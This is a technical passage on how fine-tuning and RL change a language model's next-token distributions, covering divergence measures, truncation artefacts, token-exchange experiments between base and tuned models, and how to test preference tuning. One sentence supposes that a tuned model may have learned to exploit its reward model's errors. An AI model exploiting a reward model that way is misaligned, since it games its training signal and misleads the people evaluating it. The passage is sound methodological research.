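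Predictions tend to become more certain as a response goes on. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman measured this with the branching factor (the exponential of the average entropy per token). They sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models and their tuned versions, at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, and computed the branching factor over every five tokens of output. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and continuations of random strings.

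The base models' branching factors were usually two to five times those of the tuned models. At the start of a response, the gap could be about tenfold, roughly 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. In most cases, the branching factor fell smoothly over the response for both kinds of model, even when the prompt was a random string.

The decline therefore doesn't depend on tuning. In another experiment that supports this, Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor jumped after the random tokens and then generally fell again as the model wrote more. Tuning lowered the branching factor and made its early fall steeper.

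The sizes of these gaps depend on the sampling settings. At temperature 0.6, the branching factor on the science and maths questions was 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its instruct version. These values may be close partly because of the task, but a lower temperature also leaves less uncertainty for tuning to remove. In the dog example, truncating with top-p 0.9 lowers the branching factor at position 1 from 2.28 to 1.93 for the base model and from 1.43 to 1 for the tuned model, which raises the ratio between them from 1.6 to 1.9.

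In the OLMo 2 comparison mentioned earlier, SFT reduced the branching factor more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3% versus 20.5%), but less in the 13-billion-parameter model (14.9% versus 25.6%).

Each of these models was measured on its own responses, so the results don't show how much more certain the base model becomes along the tuned model's text. A researcher who has both full distributions can compute both entropies at every position of the shared scoring text and plot them alongside the KL. If the KL falls only where the base model's entropy falls, the fitted temperature becomes an important check. The researcher can also compare early and late positions where the base model had similar entropy and top probability. If the KL is still higher at the early positions, something other than the general rise in certainty must explain the difference.

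### What truncation does to a divergence

Truncation can make the KL infinite. With top-p 0.7 at position 1 of the dog example, the tuned model keeps only "Sure", while the base model keeps "The" and "What". The truncated distributions have no tokens in common, so the KL is infinite in both directions. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which stays finite, rises from 0.44 to its maximum of 0.69.

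Truncation can also create a divergence where there was almost none, or hide a real one. These cases use top-p 0.7, and any remaining tokens have the same proportions in both models.

| Top token's probability, tuned and base | Tokens kept, tuned and base | JS before truncation | JS after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 and 0.69, with one other token | 1 and 2 | 0.0002 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 and 0.75 | 1 and 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

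In the first case, the models barely differ, but a token falls inside the cut-off for one model and outside it for the other. In the second, both models keep only the same top token, so their difference in confidence disappears.

Truncating only the tuned model keeps its KL against the base model finite, but the result then includes the effect of truncation. With top-p 0.7, a model could differ from its untruncated version by up to 0.36 nats.

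For the main analysis in *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team sampled answers from the RLVR models at temperature 1 with top-p 0.7. The team applied the same top-p cut-off before computing the JS divergence, to compare the models as they behaved under these sampling settings. It took entropies and token probabilities from estimates of the full distributions.

The team ran two checks on whether truncation affected the finding that most positions barely changed. It first repeated the DAPO analysis on the 2024 AIME problems with text sampled at top-p 0.8 and 0.9. It then kept the original sampling at 0.7 but used estimated full distributions to compute the divergence, for both DAPO and SimpleRL on the 2025 problems. In every case, the large majority of positions still had a divergence near zero. This is good evidence that truncation did not create the sparsity, even though it can greatly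 change the divergence at a single position.

These checks don't directly test the positional profile. Truncation could exaggerate the profile's decline, because the divergence becomes exactly zero wherever both models give the same token a probability above 0.7, and such positions probably become more common as predictions grow more certain. The team also plotted profiles for two smaller maths models on text sampled without truncation, but used problems from those models' training, so both the prompts and the sampling settings changed. A direct test would plot the truncated and full divergences by position on the same AIME answers.

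Storing only the most probable tokens causes a related problem. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* approximated entropy and JS divergence from only the 50 most probable tokens at each position. Such a list omits the tail of the distribution, and two models' lists may contain different tokens. If a token is missing from the base model's list, its probability under that model is unknown rather than zero.

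If the researcher can obtain the base model's probability for every token on the tuned model's list, a simple remedy is to combine all the other tokens into one "other" category. Merging tokens cannot increase a KL, so the result is a lower bound on the full KL. In the dog example, keeping only "Sure" and "other" gives 2.38 nats, close to the full 2.40. The bound would be much too low if tuning mainly moved probability among the merged tokens, so a study should also report how much probability falls outside the list.

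### What greedy text leaves out

Lin and colleagues used the tuned model's greedy responses because comparing two full distributions is difficult, particularly when the model samples its text. But greedy decoding produces only one response to each prompt. If a tuned model begins with a refusal 55% of the time and an answer 45% of the time, and each has a single opening token, greedy decoding produces only the refusal.

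In the dog example, greedy text from the tuned model leaves out the responses that begin with "The" or "What". In text sampled from the same model, those responses supply more than half of the average KL at position 2. Researchers who want to keep greedy text for its ranks can also sample several responses per prompt at temperature 1. Any difference in exact KL between the greedy and sampled text after position 1 then shows the effect of following only the greedy path.

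### Settings to report

The same distillation study gives the temperature, top-p and random seed behind its scoring text. A full report of a positional profile would state:

- the generation temperature, top-p and top-k for each model that wrote text, along with the number of responses per prompt, the length limit and the random seed
- the comparison temperature for each model
- whether the divergence used full distributions, truncated ones or stored lists, and how the study treated missing tokens
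- the fitted temperature, if there is one, with the profiles before and after the fit.

Researchers should also check which probabilities their software returns, since some programs can report them before or after applying temperature and truncation. They can check for temperature by requesting probabilities for the same prefix at two temperatures. If the values change, the software has already applied the temperature, and applying it again would distort the comparison.

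## Testing whether the positions that changed affect the outcome

A careful profile shows where tuning changed a model's predictions, but not whether those changes made its responses better. In the dog example, the KL at position 1 is 2.40 nats, but this large change doesn't affect the answer if the model names a Great Dane as often after "The" as after "Sure".

A much smaller change can affect the outcome more. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Yes", and tuning raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.45 to 0.55 at the expense of "No". The KL is only 0.02 nats, but the share of sampled answers that are correct rises by 10 percentage points. Under greedy decoding, the model's answer changes from "No" to "Yes".

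To state the difference exactly, let $V_t(v)$ be the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, when token $v$ comes next and a chosen model writes the rest. Replacing the base model's distribution at position $t$ with the tuned model's then has the effect

$$E_t = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \left(p_t(v) - q_t(v)\right) V_t(v)$$

The KL depends only on the probabilities, whereas the effect also depends on what follows each token. The KL still limits the effect, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most $\sqrt{D_t/2}$ in either direction. At 0.02 nats the limit is 10 percentage points, which the "Yes" example reaches. At 2.40 nats the formula gives more than 1, so the effect could be any size, including zero.

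Measuring the effect therefore means changing tokens while a model is writing, letting it finish, and scoring the result.

### Exchanging tokens between two models

*Sparse but Critical* calls its version of this test cross-sampling. One model writes the response, and the other supplies the token wherever the two disagree strongly.

1. Both models read the prompt and the response so far, and each produces a next-token distribution.
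2. The software computes the JS divergence between the two distributions.
3. If the divergence is above a fixed threshold, the supplying model draws the next token. Otherwise the writing model draws it.
4. The software adds the token to the prefix of both models and returns to the first step.
5. Once the supplying model has provided a set number of tokens, the writing model finishes alone.

To see how accuracy depends on the number of supplied tokens, the Qwen Pilot Team let the writing model finish the response after each exchange and graded the result. The team then returned to the unfinished response and continued exchanging tokens. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-32B and its two RLVR versions, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per response.

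The table gives the results for AIME 2024. About half the supplied tokens in the first row matched the writing model's own draw, so they changed nothing. The last count and the percentages exclude these tokens.

| Writing model | Supplying model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens supplied | Tokens that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 8.2% | Over 25% | 75 | 38 (3.9%) |
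| SimpleRL | Base | 25.5% | Under 8.3% | 51 | 29 (5%) |
| Base | DAPO | 8.2% | Over 44% | 410 | 280 (7.8%) |
| DAPO | Base | 44.8% | Under 8.5% | 258 | 173 (10.1%) |

Replacing 38 of the base model's tokens per response with tokens from the SimpleRL model was enough to triple the base model's accuracy. In the other direction, inserting 29 tokens from the base model removed the whole benefit of SimpleRL training. DAPO improved the model more, and reproducing its improvement took more replacements. The base model needed seven times as many tokens from DAPO as from SimpleRL but only twice the share of tokens in each response, which implies that the responses were much longer with DAPO.

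Even the count of tokens that differed includes some that differed by chance, because each model samples its tokens at random. Truncation makes this worse. After the team's top-p cut-off, the earlier example of 0.71 against 0.69 has a JS divergence of 0.12, which is above every threshold the team used.

The thresholds also varied between experiments, from 0.03 to 0.08 for the four rows above. With a lower threshold, more of the exchanges occur at smaller disagreements, so the counts for SimpleRL and DAPO are not strictly comparable.

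On AIME 2025, 13 changed tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's score from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. The team suggests the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's mistakes. Chance explains the gap between the mixture and SimpleRL equally well, since with 960 responses from each, sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of up to 1.5 points. The team found the same overall pattern with Mistral-Small-24B and its SimpleRL version.

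Accuracy rose steadily as the trained model supplied more tokens and fell almost as steadily in the reverse experiment, with no sudden change in either. The team also notes that the base model's substitutions were mostly plausible, and that a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the trained model's tokens. But accuracy measures the combined effect of all the substitutions, so a few of them could have caused most of the drop.

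All these results concern RLVR on mathematics, so they don't show how many tokens carry the effect of preference tuning.

### How much the exchanges prove

Some recovery was bound to happen. With a threshold of zero and no limit on exchanges, the supplying model would choose the token wherever the two distributions differed, so the mixture would behave exactly like that model. With a low threshold, the two models already agree closely at the positions where no token is exchanged.

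The paper gives a bound on the remaining difference. Let $M$ be the distribution over whole responses from the mixture, $P$ the distribution from the supplying model, $\varepsilon$ the threshold and $N_0$ the number of positions where the writing model chose the token. If the rule uses a KL threshold and there is no limit on exchanges, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, P) \le \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

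This follows from the chain rule. Positions where the token came from the supplying model contribute nothing, because the mixture and the supplying model have the same distribution there. Every other position contributes at most $\varepsilon$.

The bound is very loose. With a threshold of 0.1 and 1,000 unexchanged positions, it allows a KL of 100 nats, which is compatible with completely different responses. The experiments used a JS threshold, but the paper's JS version of the bound is no more useful. The JS divergence between whole responses can't exceed 0.69 nats, so with a threshold of 0.1 the bound adds no information once there are seven unexchanged positions.

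In practice the difference is probably much smaller because, as the paper points out, the KL at most unexchanged positions should be far below the threshold. But by Pinsker's inequality, even a total of 0.5 nats allows an accuracy gap of up to 50 percentage points. This bound doesn't guarantee that the mixture will match the trained model, so the experiment was needed.

The small number of exchanges is the more informative result, because the earlier finding that most positions barely changed came from text that the trained models wrote. The two models could have disagreed much more often on text written mostly by the base model. Matching SimpleRL's accuracy might then have taken hundreds of tokens from the trained model, but it took far fewer.

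For DAPO on AIME 2024, the team ran a control that replaced the base model's tokens with the trained model's at random positions. Accuracy rose only slowly as the number of supplied tokens increased, which rules out that any few hundred tokens from the trained model would be enough. But the count of supplied tokens included those identical to the base model's draw, which would have been most of them. If about 17% of positions diverged noticeably, as in DAPO's own text, only about 70 of 410 random exchanges would fall on such a position.

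The control therefore shows that exchanges must occur where the models differ to affect the outcome, but not that the positions with the largest divergence matter most. A stricter control would match the number of tokens that actually changed and compare exchanges at positions of moderate and high divergence.

A training experiment in the same paper also gives little reason to single out the high-divergence positions. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and weighted each token according to how much recent updates had changed the model's prediction at that position. Average accuracy on three sets of maths problems was 42.5% with standard DAPO, 45.1% with more weight on the positions that were changing most, and 44.9% with more weight on those changing least. However, this divergence was between successive versions of the model during training, rather than between the trained model and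 its base.

The reverse experiment needs a different control. Replacing the trained model's tokens with the base model's may lower accuracy because training taught it better choices at those positions, or because unfamiliar tokens disrupt its reasoning. To distinguish these explanations, one could draw the replacements from the trained model's own distribution at a higher temperature, chosen so that the average divergence is the same as for the base model. If accuracy fell just as far, the drop would reflect sensitivity to disruption more than the loss of what training taught.

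*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer exchange method that compares the two models' greedy tokens instead of their divergence. The RL model supplies its greedy token where the two differ, and the base model samples as usual elsewhere. The RL model supplied 4.0% of all tokens. In 38 responses examined more closely, 96.1% of the supplied tokens changed the text. The rest had a different token ID from the base model's greedy choice but decoded to the same characters. This rule wastes fewer exchanges, but it misses positions where training changed the model's confidence but not its first choice.

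### Where in the response the exchanges matter

Cross-sampling exchanges tokens in order, starting at the first position above the threshold. Using the trained model's tokens for just the first few exchanges improved accuracy, even though the base model wrote the rest of the response. In the reverse direction, replacing the trained model's tokens with the base model's in the first few exchanges noticeably reduced accuracy. These results show that early tokens can matter, but not that they matter more than later ones, because no experiment made exchanges only later in the response.

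A positional test would allow exchanges only within one range of positions, such as 1 to 50 or 501 to 550, and would change the same number of tokens in each range. Both groups would have to exclude responses that end before position 501, because otherwise the later exchanges would apply only to the longer responses.

A related test exchanges tokens at the start of every sentence. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning, with much smaller models. The models' top tokens differed at about 40% of sentence openings, falling to about 15% within a few tokens. Across whole responses, disagreement with models that had no reasoning training fell to about 20% and then rose to about 30%.

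Li and colleagues then had the large model write the first few tokens of a sentence and a weaker model complete it. On four sets of mathematics and science questions, the combination kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance, so the sentence openings evidently supplied much of what the weaker model lacked. But the large model sometimes wrote past the opening, because the weaker model took over only after the two models' top tokens had matched several times in a row.

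The result may not apply to ordinary assistants. When Li and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned model with its base model, they found that the two disagreed at a low rate and that the disagreements were spread fairly evenly within sentences.

### Supplying words where the base model is unsure

The experiment by Fei and colleagues comes closer to testing preference tuning because one of its tuned models, Llama-2-chat, was trained with RLHF as well as SFT. Their method, Nudging, chooses positions by the base model's uncertainty instead of by divergence. The small tuned model supplies a word wherever the large base model's top probability falls below 0.4 for Llama-2, or 0.3 for Gemma-2 and OLMo. The table shows average accuracy on 11 sets of questions.

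| Large base and small tuned model | Large base alone | Small tuned alone | Both together | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70 and 7 billion parameters | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2, 27 and 2 billion | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo, 7 and 1 billion | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

With Gemma-2, the small model supplied only about 5% of the tokens, half the usual share. Many of the supplied words were stylistic. On one arithmetic problem about apple slices, the base model Llama-2-70b immediately gave a wrong sum. When the small model began the response with an offer to solve the problem step by step, Llama-2-70b listed each person's slices and got the right total, even though the offer contained no information about the apples.

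The exact words seem to matter less than the kind of response they introduce. A larger tuned model was no better at supplying them. Words from Llama-2-7b-chat raised the GSM8K score of Gemma-2-27b, a base model from another family, from 6.7% to 65.3%, although Llama-2-7b-chat alone scored 25.5%.

Nudging has two weaknesses as a test of what tuning changed. First, the supplied words come from a small model rather than from the tuned version of the large one. At shifted positions on GSM8K, the large tuned model's top token was among the small model's top three 83% of the time for Llama-2, but only 38% of the time for OLMo. The experiment shows that a few words can produce much of the benefit of tuning, but they may not be the words the large tuned model would have used.

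The second weakness is that the small model also determines when the response ends. Whenever it has to supply a word, it first writes a short continuation, and if that continuation ends the response, the software adds it and stops. Since base models tend to run on after answering, better stopping could account for part of the gain. A simple control would let the small model end the response but supply no other words.

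### Forcing a different first token

When divergence peaks early, the first token is an obvious one to test. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) ranked the possible first tokens of a response by probability, forced the model to start with one of them, and let it write the rest normally. They skipped blank space and control markers, so the forced token was usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To".

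| Model and problems | Probability of top token | Probability of 20th token | Accuracy after top token | Accuracy after 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.653 | 0.000013 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BigMath | 0.606 | 0.000046 | 31.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, GSM8K | 0.974 | 0.0000038 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma4-31B-it, GSM8K | 0.995 | 0.0000003 | 96.7% | 96.6% |

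The probabilities differ by factors of thousands to millions, while accuracy differs by at most 6.3 points in any of the nine combinations of model and problem set. At this position, the much higher probability a model gives one opening is weak evidence of which openings lead to correct answers.

Kim and No describe correctness as nearly flat, which fits the easier GSM8K problems better than the harder BigMath ones. On BigMath, the 20th token lowered accuracy by 5.7 points from 31.0%, so the model lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers. On GSM8K, the same model lost less than 3% of its correct answers.

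The effect of an opening also depends on which model writes the rest. The base version of Gemma4-31B fell from 70.0% when it opened with its top-ranked token to 55.3% when it opened with its 20th, while the tuned version hardly changed. Tuning may have made the model better at recovering from an unusual opening. Or, because each model ranked its own tokens, the base model's 20th token may have been a worse opening than the tuned model's. Giving both models the same openings would help separate these explanations.

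These results are compatible with the cross-sampling results, where exchanging early tokens did affect accuracy. The exchanged tokens came from the first few positions of high divergence, which need not include the first token. AIME problems are also much harder than GSM8K problems, so a poor choice of method may be harder to correct.

Training can make an opening more common even when it contributes nothing to the solution. GRPO gives every token in a successful response the same credit, so it reinforces the usual opening along with the steps that solved the problem. Kim and No found that the top opening became steadily more probable during training. When they removed the first token from the training loss, accuracy on GSM8K was 84.6%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary GRPO. The improvement therefore didn't require reinforcing the opening directly, although updates from later tokens could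 still have changed it. Part of an early peak after RLVR may be a by-product of giving every token the same credit.

Changing the first token can change the meaning of the rest of a response even when accuracy stays the same. Kim and No deleted the first token from each response and measured how much the remaining texts differed in meaning. Responses that began with the 20th most likely token were more varied than normally sampled ones, and responses that began with a token drawn evenly from the top 20 were the most varied. Scoring only the final answer would not detect this difference, but a reader comparing two essays or two pieces of advice might notice it.

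### What a test of preference tuning would need

A test of preference tuning should have the tuned model write responses while its SFT checkpoint supplies the tokens at the positions that changed, and then swap the two models' roles. The main difficulty is measuring the outcome. No program can check whether one answer to an everyday question is better than another, so people or a judging model have to compare responses. The judge should not be the reward model used in training, because the tuned model may have learned to exploit that model's errors.

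Some experiments, including the earlier test of refusal openings, have already measured outcomes. GPT-4o rated answers to open-ended requests on five qualities, and Nudging averaged 4.24 out of 5 for Llama-2 and 4.41 for Gemma-2. Lin and colleagues' prompt with three example answers scored slightly higher, at 4.39 and 4.45, but did much worse than Nudging on the 11 sets of questions with definite answers. Which intervention appears to reproduce tuning better therefore depends on the outcome measured.

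A judge also sees the exchanged tokens, so it may reward a friendly opening even if the rest of the answer is unchanged, whereas a maths checker ignores the opening. Two further versions of each response can separate the opening's appeal from its effect on the rest of the answer. The first version measures the appeal by joining the new opening to the original continuation, provided the result still reads naturally. The second measures the effect on the rest of the answer by having the model write a new continuation after the new opening and showing the judge only that continuation.

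Response length needs similar care, because exchanging a token can lead to a longer answer and judges may prefer longer answers regardless of quality. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) measures preference alignment with the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for this. Its method is also well suited to testing openings. A small aligned model drafts the beginning, and the base model takes over once the probability it gives the drafted tokens, averaged over several positions, is high enough. The handover point varies between responses, so a comparison with later exchanges would also have to match the number of supplied tokens.

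An experiment needs at least four sets of exchanges, each with the same average number of changed tokens, to find out whether the opening of a response matters more than the rest.

| Where the tuned model supplies tokens | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| High-divergence positions in the first 20 tokens | The effect of changes to the opening |
| High-divergence positions after the first 20 tokens | The effect of later changes |
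| Low-divergence positions where the two models' draws differ | Whether large divergences matter more than small ones |
| Random positions where the two models' draws differ | Whether choosing by divergence helps at all |

Every row should use the same prompts, and the responses should be long enough for later exchanges to take place. Judgements are noisy, so the test needs many prompts. With one comparison per prompt and a win rate near 50%, about 2,400 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of 2 percentage points either way.

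The test should also measure how varied the responses are. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a method that switches between a base model and its aligned version at each token, because the base model's outputs are more diverse and the aligned model's are better. An exchange could improve individual responses while making responses to the same prompt more alike. To detect this, the test needs to sample several responses to each prompt and score how much they differ, separately from their quality.
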